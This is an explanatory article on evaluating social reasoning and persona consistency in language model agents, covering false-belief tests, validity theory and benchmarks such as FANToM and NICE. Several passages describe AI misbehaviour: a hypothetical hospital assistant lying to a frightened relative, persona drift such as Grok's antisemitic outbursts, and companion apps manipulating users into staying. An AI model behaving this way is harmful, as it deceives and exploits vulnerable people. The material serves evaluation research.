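# Evaluating Social Reasoning and Persona Consistency in Language Model Agents

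## Theory of mind, personas and the systems under test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain their behavior. Persona consistency is how well a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, keeps to one character over time. Psychologists have tested theory of mind in apes and children since the late 1970s. Tests of persona consistency are much newer, dating from when companies began offering chat assistants to the public.

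Suppose a hospital adds an assistant, Nell, to a group chat in which Ruth, Daniel and Miriam arrange visits to their mother. The hospital has instructed the model behind Nell to act as a friendly visits coordinator, give out times and send medical questions to the ward. On Monday Nell posts that the mother's operation has moved from Thursday to Friday. Ruth is out of the chat that day and can't see the older messages when she rejoins on Tuesday. When she writes that she will see everyone "on the day", Nell needs to work out that she still means Thursday to give a useful reply. That night Daniel, who is frightened, writes to Nell for an hour. He wants it to promise that the operation will go well, then to stop sounding like a receptionist, and finally to admit that the ward is hiding something.

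Getting Ruth's date right takes social reasoning, because the model has to work out who has read what and keep that separate from the true date. Staying steady under Daniel's messages takes persona consistency. A model might correct Ruth at once but agree with Daniel, forty messages into the night, that the doctors are lying, or it might remain a courteous coordinator throughout but let Ruth turn up a day early. The two abilities overlap, since reading Daniel's fear correctly also takes social reasoning, and a model that reads it well is better able both to calm him and to manipulate him.

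### What theory of mind means

The term "theory of mind" comes from an experiment with a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) applied it to any creature that attributes mental states such as wanting, knowing or guessing to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They left aside whether the chimpanzee's theory was good or complete.

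Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, which involved a box weighed down with cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices to mean that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But they also suggested that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she herself would do in the actor's place. They conceded that this experiment could not decide between the explanations. The same difficulty applies to every later test in which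 a right answer has more than one possible source.

Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals and intentions of others, and what others see and know. They found no experiment showing that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

Rakoczy (2022) describes the core of theory of mind as belief-desire psychology: representing how others take the world to be, how they want it to be, and what they would rationally do given both. If someone's belief matches the facts, an observer can predict what they will do from the facts alone, without considering the belief. To test whether a subject represents another person's belief, the experimenter therefore has to use a false one.

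### Sally, Anne and the orders of belief

Wimmer and Perner published a false-belief task in 1983. Children aged three to nine watched two sketches in which a protagonist puts an object in one place, x, and the object is moved to another place, y, while he is away. The children then had to point to where he would look for it when he returned. According to the abstract, as reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to x in both sketches, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

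In the next part of the sketches, the protagonist wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Because he is mistaken about the location, his lie will send the rival to y, where the object really is, and his honest advice will send the friend to the wrong place. Children who had identified his belief correctly also worked out where he would send the other person 85% of the time. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that an agent must understand that others can have false beliefs in order to plant one deliberately. Research on deception by language models therefore relies on these tasks.

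The best-known version is simpler. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted it out with dolls for autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and a comparison group. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. If a child gets either of these questions wrong, the child has not followed the story, and a wrong answer about Sally reveals little about the child's grasp of beliefs.

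The task includes those extra questions because it demands more than theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) point out that a child has to follow two characters through a narrative, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Failure at any of these can look like a failure to understand belief. The Sally-Anne story therefore already has the problem of validity, which is whether a task measures what it is meant to measure.

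Researchers sort such questions by order, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of mental-state attributions a question requires. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. The question about Sally is a false-belief question if she is wrong about where the marble is, and a true-belief question if she watched through the door as it was moved. A good test needs both kinds, since a subject that always names the original hiding place will pass every false-belief item without thinking about anyone's belief.

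In the standard Sally-Anne story, first-order and second-order questions have the same answer, the basket, so a second-order test needs a story in which the answers differ. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses one. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, not noticing that Murat sees her as he passes the window. Later, when both are out, their mother finds the chocolate while cleaning and puts it in the TV stand.

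| Question | Order | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate now? | Zero | TV stand |
| Where will Murat look for it? | First | Toy box |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look for it? | Second | Drawer |

The mother's part in the story makes wrong answers informative because it gives each level of reasoning a different answer. Without her, "toy box" would be correct for both of the upper rows, and a child who gave it in reply to the bottom question might be reporting either the facts or Murat's belief. Arslan and colleagues asked 72 children aged five and six questions of this kind, and only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, so most of the children who erred had considered Murat's belief but not what another person thought he believed. Children typically begin to pass first-order tasks at around four and second-order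 tasks one to three years later.

Second-order cases, which involve beliefs about beliefs, also arise in ordinary life. Suppose Ruth has phoned the ward and learned that the operation is on Friday, but Daniel does not know that she phoned. He will keep sending her worried reminders, and to explain them we have to consider what he believes about Ruth's beliefs. The classic second-order story, which also appears in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, is similar. Two characters separately hear that an ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. Higher orders exist, but Premack and Woodruff thought that about four levels of embedding would make people uncomfortable.

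The dispute over whether language models have theory of mind began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski claimed that recent models could solve false-belief tasks and that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of their training. Tomer Ullman responded the same year with slightly altered stories that a model got wrong. Other sceptics, listed by Chen and colleagues, called the abilities superficial and unstable. Some also suspected that the published tasks had appeared in the models' training text. For the 2024 version of Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, according to Keller and Eisenmann. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

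### Agents, system prompts and two kinds of persona

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. Nell is a language model agent, which consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary computer code around it. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, calls outside tools such as a calendar, and tracks the state of the task. This matters for scoring because the harness can also cause errors. If Nell's harness passes on the messages but no record of who joined or left, the chat gives the model no evidence that Ruth missed Monday's post, and the resulting error comes from the harness.

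The harness also manages the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The hospital's description of Nell would go there. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the whole arrangement as a function:

rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reply in round t, p is the system message that assigns a persona, hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before that round and uₜ is the user's latest message. If p gives the model a character, the model has an assigned persona. A developer can also assign one by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the character. If p is empty, the replies show the default persona, the assistant character that appears when nobody has asked for another.

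In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of where the default persona comes from. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text written by and about people requires it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant is like a character in a story, distinct from the network that generates the story. They are unsure how complete the account is. The network may only simulate characters, or it may have some agency of its own and play the Assistant for its own ends. An evaluator can measure how steady the character is without knowing which is true, but steadiness would be less reassuring if the network had its own ends.

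A model can be consistent in an assigned character without being consistent in its default persona, or the reverse, and the two kinds of consistency can conflict. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned models fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and kept the conversations going for more than a hundred rounds. The characters faded, and the models returned to their ordinary behaviour. A company that sells role-play would consider this a failure of consistency, but someone worried about the default persona would see the model returning to it. Conversely, a model that takes on any requested character and never breaks it may also be one that a persistent user can talk out of its default persona.

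Nell could fail in either way. Late at night, it might drop the coordinator's manner and answer Daniel as a plain AI assistant that urges him to ring someone he trusts, which would lose the assigned persona but keep the default. It might instead keep Nell's name and cheerful tone but lose the default's honesty by telling him that the ward is hiding something.

Models can also take on a role to different degrees. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, sort replies into three categories: the model plays the role fully and never mentions being an AI, it shows some features of the role while still identifying as an AI, or it does not take on the role. They had noticed that models asked to be a lawyer, for instance, often offered legal help while saying that they were language models. A hospital would presumably want the second kind of reply from Nell, whereas the maker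 of a vampire game would count it as a fault. A measure of consistency is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator has specified what the model should be consistent with.

A model's default persona can also change while people are using the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites a brief period when xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, and mentions subtler shifts, such as models starting to flatter users. Persona drift refers more narrowly to a model moving away from its assigned or default persona within one conversation or working session.

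### Target, auditor and judge

Testing Nell on real frightened relatives would be slow and wrong, so evaluators often have other models play the relatives. The target is the model under test. The auditor is the model that stages the test, and it might play Daniel, with instructions about what he fears and when to press harder. The judge is the model that grades the transcript afterwards.

Researchers use a model as a judge mainly because there are too many replies for people to read. Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with five system prompts for each and 240 questions, which produced 330,000 replies per target, and had a model grade how fully each reply expressed its role. A judge may, however, make errors that nobody notices. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked theirs against a person who rated 250 responses by hand. Agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance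 and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. That is respectable, though it rests on a single human rater who was also an author. Chen and colleagues note that when a benchmark uses GPT-4 to grade free-text answers about beliefs, as one did, the grading may only be as good as GPT-4's own theory of mind.

Instead of using an auditor, an evaluator can send every target the same prepared list of user messages. This makes the targets easy to compare, but the messages can't be adapted to the target's replies. If the target gives Daniel an unusually kind answer, his next scripted message stays the same.

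### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do in given circumstances. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference with a system that could assign staff to tasks in the best way but regularly does not, because it favours one gender or age group. In their other example, a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills suggest.

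They also give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the level of the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a how sharply the item separates strong from weak, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, θ becomes the strength of the tendency and the item has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

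P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The curve is shaped like a hill, with a band of suitable values in the middle and failure on both sides. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best offer. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no value is too high, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

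Evaluating Nell requires both kinds of measurement. Nell can never be too skilled at tracking who knows what, but it can show Daniel too little warmth or too much. Too little would make it useless to him at midnight, and too much would lead it to promise him that his mother will be fine.

Regulators have started to distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities. How a model will behave once released is a separate question, because that also depends on the harness, the system prompt, who is writing to the model and for how long. Testers can only guess at these conditions in a laboratory.

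## Deciding what a score is meant to show

Suppose the company that supplies the model behind Nell tells the hospital that it scored 95% on a theory-of-mind test. The hospital can't tell from that score whether Nell will notice that Ruth has the wrong date, much less whether it is safe to leave Daniel alone with it at midnight. The evaluator's first step is therefore to write down what the hospital wants to claim about Nell, because no one can choose a test whose result would support the claim or count against it until the claim is stated.

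### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers questions about beliefs correctly | Right answers on new stories, with control questions for memory and comprehension |
| The model uses beliefs when it acts | Its choices in an interaction, compared with the best choice given what the other party believes |
| The model tends to act in a certain way | Its behaviour over many situations in which it could easily have acted otherwise |
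| The model will cause a certain harm at a certain rate | Outcomes for real people, and a count of how many people used it |

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. Asked when Ruth thinks the operation is, Nell might correctly answer "Thursday" but still reply to Ruth's message with "See you then!" *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is giving the correct answer, from functional theory of mind, which is using such inferences to choose what to do. In its experiments, models played simple games in which each player's payoff depended on both players' choices. Models could be good at either kind and poor at the other, even with very simple partners.

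A good outcome doesn't show that the model understood the other person. For example, an assistant can negotiate a good deal without accurately predicting how the other side will respond (Jiang and Wang, 2026, *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*). Jiang and Wang classified the main evaluations in 106 works. Forty measured success at a task, 32 predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 inferred what another agent currently thought or felt. Only nine measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen, and only two of those, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, compared the response with an explicit forecast. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that made this comparison. They do not present this as a figure for the whole field, since they found both positive cases only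 in a later, targeted search.

Recorded conversations can't easily show what effect a message has. Suppose nurses mostly send reassuring messages to relatives who have already calmed down. A model trained on the hospital's old chats will learn that calm follows reassurance, and may wrongly predict that reassurance will calm Daniel. The old chats give P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h and an action a that somebody chose to take. To choose its next message, Nell needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y if it sets the action itself. Jiang and Wang propose recording the model's forecast p of whether the person will accept, then choosing between two prepared messages at random. The error is (p − Y)², where Y is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The forecast must have a lower error than one based on the conversation alone and one based on each message's average success.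 Even this would not show that the model makes good decisions. In the tutoring study, forecasts improved while the teaching policy chosen with them earned a lower reward.

Claims about a model's tendencies need a test that the model has the ability to pass. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect a bias than a lack of skill. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, general capability was largely unrelated to how safely a model behaved, so a more capable Nell would not necessarily be safer.

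Showing harm to people requires further evidence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes an objection by Ibrahim and colleagues that evaluations can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behaviour. If Nell tells Daniel that the ward is hiding something, the transcript shows the lie but not whether he believed it or stopped his mother's treatment. A rate of harm also needs a denominator, such as the number of frightened relatives who wrote to Nell that year, which only records from after release can confirm.

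### Construct validity and predictive validity

Whether the Sally-Anne story tests a grasp of belief is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The term dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separate, later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl explain that an investigator checks it by giving people the test, measuring the outcome independently for the same people, and computing the correlation between the two.

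A test can have either kind of validity without the other. A set of false-belief stories might measure belief tracking well but not predict how Nell treats Daniel. A model's size might predict its score on many social tests, but size is not a measure of social understanding. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, do not clearly define the property they are meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity.

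Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on related tasks. They gave 23 open models four such benchmarks and eight other tasks. The benchmarks included Social IQA, which has questions about people's motives and reactions, and the other tasks included false-belief stories. Some correlations were high. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, had a rank correlation of 0.883 with scores on the false-belief stories. But once they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three other benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant.

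With 23 models, such an analysis can miss a real effect. In a separate check, the commonsense scores did improve predictions of false-belief performance for model families that the researchers had left out when fitting. Overall, the benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains, so having "social" in its name isn't a good reason to choose a test for Nell. The outcomes were also multiple-choice tests, which are very different from a conversation with a frightened man.

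### Nomological networks

A nomological network is an explicit set of expected relations between a property and other measures. For theory of mind, a researcher might expect models that track beliefs well to also understand hints and irony, and expect belief tracking to have little to do with spelling. Cronbach and Meehl held that such a property gets its meaning from these relations, since nobody can observe it directly.

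Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that anyone who credits models with human-like capabilities needs such a network. When people hear that a model has theory of mind, they assume it has the other abilities that go with theory of mind in humans. A single task can't justify that assumption. He therefore wants researchers to begin with the network and build the benchmark in four steps:

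1. State which tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a test for each task, and check that its items represent the task, that the models haven't seen them in training, and that its scores agree with those of other tests of the same task.
3. Combine the tests into one score and compare it with other scores across many models. It should correlate with related capabilities (convergent validity) and not with unrelated ones (discriminant validity).
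4. Where the results conflict with the network, revise the tests or the network.

No rule settles which of the two to revise. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, which is hard to establish for a language model. On Messick and Kane's account, validity is a property of the argument from a score to a conclusion. Freiesleben thinks this account helps too little in defining the property being tested, though he accepts that the approaches can complement each other. An evaluator can use a network to define belief tracking and Kane's kind of argument to decide what the hospital can conclude from a score.

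In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested one relation in such a network, between theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Across 48 models, average accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. Better models may be better at everything, so the researchers also compared two predictors of a model's pragmatics score, accounting for model size and type in both cases. Its theory-of-mind score was a better predictor than its score on two general language benchmarks. This is good evidence that general language skill doesn't fully explain the correlation. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on general reasoning ability, which the comparison did not include.

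The human network is itself poorly supported. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* compares results on two standard tests. In Strange Stories, people explain why characters say things they don't literally mean, and in Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they judge mental states from photographs of eyes. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the two tests was only 0.089, and the confidence interval included zero. One response, which *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* recommends, is to divide theory of mind into components and match each test to one of them. This seems right for models too, but it means evaluators have no finished human network to copy.

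### Estimating validity from the scores themselves

A rival approach begins with a large table of benchmark scores and uses statistics to look for the capabilities behind them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is the model's levels on a smaller number of hidden capabilities, L is the table of how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e is the error. If two benchmarks measure the same capability, both should have large entries for it in L, and an unrelated benchmark should have a small one.

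Language models differ enormously in size, and size affects almost every score. When Kearns fitted the ordinary factor model to 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and that factor rose with model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence the capabilities and assumes an S-shaped relation between capabilities and scores. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Most of this change seems to come from the S-shaped relation, because a version without size gave almost the same split. Adding size improved the balance between fit and simplicity. On held-out tasks, the new model's average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

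Factor analysis can show that a set of scores shares a common factor, but a person still has to interpret that factor. A factor common to ten false-belief tests might be belief tracking, or it might be skill at following short stories about moved objects. Statistics and theory were meant to be used together from the start. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, points out that Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to quantify validity using nomological networks, and that few have done so.

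### The Theory Trace Card

Few evaluators will build a whole network before testing a hospital assistant. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) offers a shorter exercise, a one-page form with four parts, based on Kane's account. Kane divides the argument for what a score shows into three inferences: from the responses to a score, from the sampled items to all tasks of that kind, and from those tasks to behaviour elsewhere. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues filled in a card for Kosinski's false-belief tests.

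| Part of the card | What the evaluator records | Entry for Kosinski's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The theory adopted and the components it gives the capability | Theory of mind, with a cognitive part (tracking beliefs) and an affective part (tracking emotions) |
| Components exercised | Which of those components the test uses | Belief tracking |
| Task | What the model must do, in what format, and how scoring works | Short stories with true-belief controls and reversed versions; credit only if every answer for a scenario is right |
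| Inference and limits | What the score supports and where it stops | Supports belief tracking; short texts only, no cues such as gaze, possible cultural bias |

In the top two entries, the theory has two components but the test uses only one, so a high score presented as "theory of mind" covers only part of what the term means. For Nell, a high score would be some evidence about whether Nell can recognise Ruth's mistake about the date, but none about whether Nell can recognise Daniel's fear. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had to list the components themselves because Kosinski's paper did not.

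The paper opens with Tessa, a helpline chatbot that the National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave people advice on losing weight and cutting calories. The paper doesn't report which tests Tessa had passed, so the case shows what is at stake but doesn't prove that a misread score caused the failure. The paper acknowledges that the card can't show that the chosen theory is correct, and that two careful evaluators may fill it in differently. It includes worked examples but no trial of whether readers draw better conclusions with a card.

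### Dividing social intelligence into parts

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, applies the same thinking to social intelligence as a whole. It is based on a theory of how people process social information, which the researchers refined with 23 experts. The benchmark has four categories: cognition (understanding social cues), interaction (responding to them), experience (learning from feedback) and norms (the rules that govern the other three). These divide into 11 dimensions and 34 facets. Each of the 137 items targets one facet. The model ranks three possible responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the full order is correct.

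Five leading models of April 2026 averaged 75.1% overall, compared with 70.4% for 14 adults, but on communication the models scored 42.8% and the adults 51.8%. A reader given only the overall scores might have concluded that the models were more socially able than people. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the models on communication but came last overall. Results for the finer divisions are less reliable. Qi and colleagues report the largest gap in multi-turn conversations, but the test has only 12 items across all six facets of communication, and on the multi-turn items one model got everything right and another got everything wrong.

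What a score shows depends as much on the test's format as on its theory. NICE's self-consistency dimension covers keeping a stable role and personality, and the models scored 72.2% on it, compared with 58.3% for the people. But ranking a consistent reply above an inconsistent one is a different task from staying in character through forty messages from Daniel. The experts' agreement also supports the choice of items more than the divisions between dimensions. Testing those divisions would require checking whether scores on the 11 dimensions vary separately across many more than five models.

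### A worked example: the grieving user

A company wants to say of its product, "this companion agent will not exploit a grieving user," such as a recently widowed man who talks to the agent every night. The words "will not" make this a claim that the harm never happens, although the sentence sounds like a description of the agent's tendencies.

"Exploit" needs a definition too. It might mean using his loss, against his interests, to keep him talking, get him to pay or draw him away from other people. By that definition, an agent that pressures everyone equally to stay has not exploited his grief, although the pressure may hurt him more than it hurts most people. A broader definition would count any manipulation of a grieving person. The company has to choose before it sees results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever definition lets its agent pass.

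Tests of emotional understanding, such as those in NICE, can help show whether an agent recognises grief, but not what it does with that knowledge. Qi and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high overall score as an endorsement of the agent as a companion for vulnerable people.

Other benchmarks measure the agent's behaviour more directly. *INTIMA* (2025) tests companionship behaviour, drawing on psychological theories of attachment and Reddit users' accounts. It can show whether an agent's replies encourage attachment, but linking attachment to exploitation requires a further argument. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulated user whose disclosures depend on how the agent behaves, and it separates warmth from substance. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, which is a good reason not to treat a warm tone as evidence of care. Because the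 user is simulated, the benchmark can't show how months of these conversations affect a real person, such as a widower.

The most direct evidence about tendencies comes from a method in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). A GPT model, posing as a user, chatted with real companion apps and then said goodbye. Human coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, such as making the user feel that he was leaving too soon or carrying on as if he had not said goodbye. This method tests the whole app, including its system prompt and harness. It doesn't test the effect of grief, but the company could add that by running every conversation twice, mentioning the wife's death in only one version, and comparing how often the agent tries to stop the user from leaving.

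More pressure in the conversations that mention the death would refute a claim that the agent does not target grief. One confirmed case of exploitation would refute the original sentence, but no number of clean conversations can prove it. If n independent conversations contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is one in a thousand after 3,000 clean conversations. The company should therefore name a rate it is prepared to defend, such as fewer than one bereaved user in a thousand each year, and say in advance how many confirmed cases would make it withdraw the claim. Until it has records from real bereaved users, it can say only how often the agent used these tactics on simulated ones.

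## Testing beliefs with stories and questions

The easiest claim to test is that a model answers questions about beliefs correctly. The evaluator needs a text in which some characters know more than others, questions about the text, and an answer key.

### From a story to a set of questions

The evaluator starts by writing a story in which a character misses something. In the hospital chat, Daniel and Miriam read Nell's post about the move to Friday, but Ruth did not. The evaluator can write a set of questions from this difference alone.

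| Question | What it checks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is the operation? | Grasp of the facts | Friday |
| When was it going to be at first? | Memory | Thursday |
| When does Ruth think it is? | Belief | Thursday |
| Which of the three could say correctly when it is? | Who knows, with the date left out | Daniel and Miriam |
| Which of the three know that it is on Friday? | Who knows, with the date supplied | Daniel and Miriam |
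| Does Ruth know that it is on Friday? | The same, as a yes or no | No |

The top two are controls, like the extra questions in the Sally-Anne task. The evaluator also writes a second version of the story in which Ruth is online when Nell posts. The wording is almost identical, but Ruth now thinks the operation is on Friday.

A story must not give the answer away. A sentence like "Ruth did not see the message" lets a model answer by copying. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) left words such as "see" and "notice" out of their stories, so a model has to infer from the situation what a character could have known. The stories should also be new, because older test items may have appeared in a model's training text. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) list this contamination and inconsistent controls among the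 reasons false-belief results for language models have been unreliable. They tested 17 open models on a balanced set of 192 versions of the false-belief task.

Evaluators need people for two tasks. Annotators first check that each item makes sense and that its answer key is correct. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three annotators accepted every aspect of it, which left 1,147 of the 3,600 stories. Other people then answer the finished questions to provide a human score for comparison. Some evaluators also search for stories that a particular model gets wrong, which is a separate method and changes what a score means.

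### FANToM

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to conversations. The benchmark has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations written by a language model. In these conversations, people who have just met make small talk, and they come and go to fetch a coffee or answer the phone. In one, Kailey leaves for a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever.

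A BeliefQ asks what a character thinks, for example "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" The model either writes its own answer or chooses between two. Here the right answer is that Kailey does not know, because she did not hear the breed mentioned. The wrong option, a golden retriever, draws on the whole conversation. The researchers made the wrong answers share more words with the text than the right ones, so that a model can't pass by matching words.

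An AnswerabilityQ gives the model a factual question, such as what breed Linda's dog is, and asks who knows the correct answer. The model has to find the answer and then work out who heard it. An InfoAccessQ supplies the answer too, so the model only has to work out who heard it. For both types, the model is asked either to list everyone who knows or to answer yes or no for each person. A list with a missing or extra name scores zero.

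All these questions depend on who heard Linda. If a model answers some of them correctly but not others, Kim and colleagues call its success "illusory" theory of mind. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time but gave the right list of names for only 37.8% of AnswerabilityQs and 36.4% of InfoAccessQs.

The fact questions help explain the mistakes. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than the June version on facts (77.6 against 62.9, measured by word overlap) but much worse when it had to write out a character's belief (29.3% against 65.3%). We would expect this pattern from a model that understands a conversation well but assumes that everyone in it heard everything.

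The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) objects that some questions are confusing because they imply that a character has a belief when the right answer is that the character has none. It also notes that FANToM has no deception, since the answer key treats everything characters say as true. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), which added notes to FANToM on who perceived what, made a further simplification by assuming that a character takes in every remark between joining and leaving. That assumption would often fail in the hospital chat, where Miriam can be in the group on Monday but not look at her phone until Wednesday.

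### The arithmetic of strict scoring

FANToM's "All" score counts a set of questions about the same piece of information as correct only if the model answers every question correctly. Each set covers five types of question: the multiple-choice BeliefQ and both formats of the AnswerabilityQ and the InfoAccessQ. Kosinski's false-belief tests applied a similar rule to eight versions of each scenario.

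A strict score can be far below the accuracies behind it. Suppose a model answers five questions with 90% accuracy on each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so it passes only 59% of sets. But errors about one conversation are unlikely to be independent. A model that overlooks Kailey's exit will probably get several questions wrong at once, and the more its errors overlap, the more sets it passes.

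| How the errors fall | Sets with all five right |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same set | 50% |
| Independently | 59% |
| Always in the same sets | 90% |

In FANToM, eleven student volunteers worked through 32 sets of questions and scored 93.8% on beliefs and 90.6% on each kind of list. If their errors had been independent, they would have got everything right in 77% of sets. They did so in 87.5%, or 28 of the 32, so most of their mistakes fell in the same few conversations. GPT-4's errors overlapped as well. It scored 73.3% on beliefs, 28.6% on AnswerabilityQs and 29.0% on InfoAccessQs, counting the last two only when both formats were right. Independent errors would have given it an All score, the share of sets with everything right, of 6%, but it scored 12.3%. Even with complete overlap it could not have passed 28.6%, so GPT-4 did badly mainly because it was poor at saying who knew what,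 and only partly because its answers were inconsistent.

The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks. The yes-or-no questions cover every person in the conversation, so a model must give about eleven answers in a typical set. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the model gets the whole set right only 31% of the time. The students answered three questions per set, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them for a yes or no about people they had already listed. That is reasonable for a student who would not contradict the list a minute later. Models do contradict their lists, so they can fail a set in ways that the students could not.

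### The 2026 rerun

In 2026 Lukas Frei ran newer models on 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, a sample that kept the original mix of question types and conversation lengths. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The human score from 2023 was 87.5%, and GPT-4's was 12.3%.

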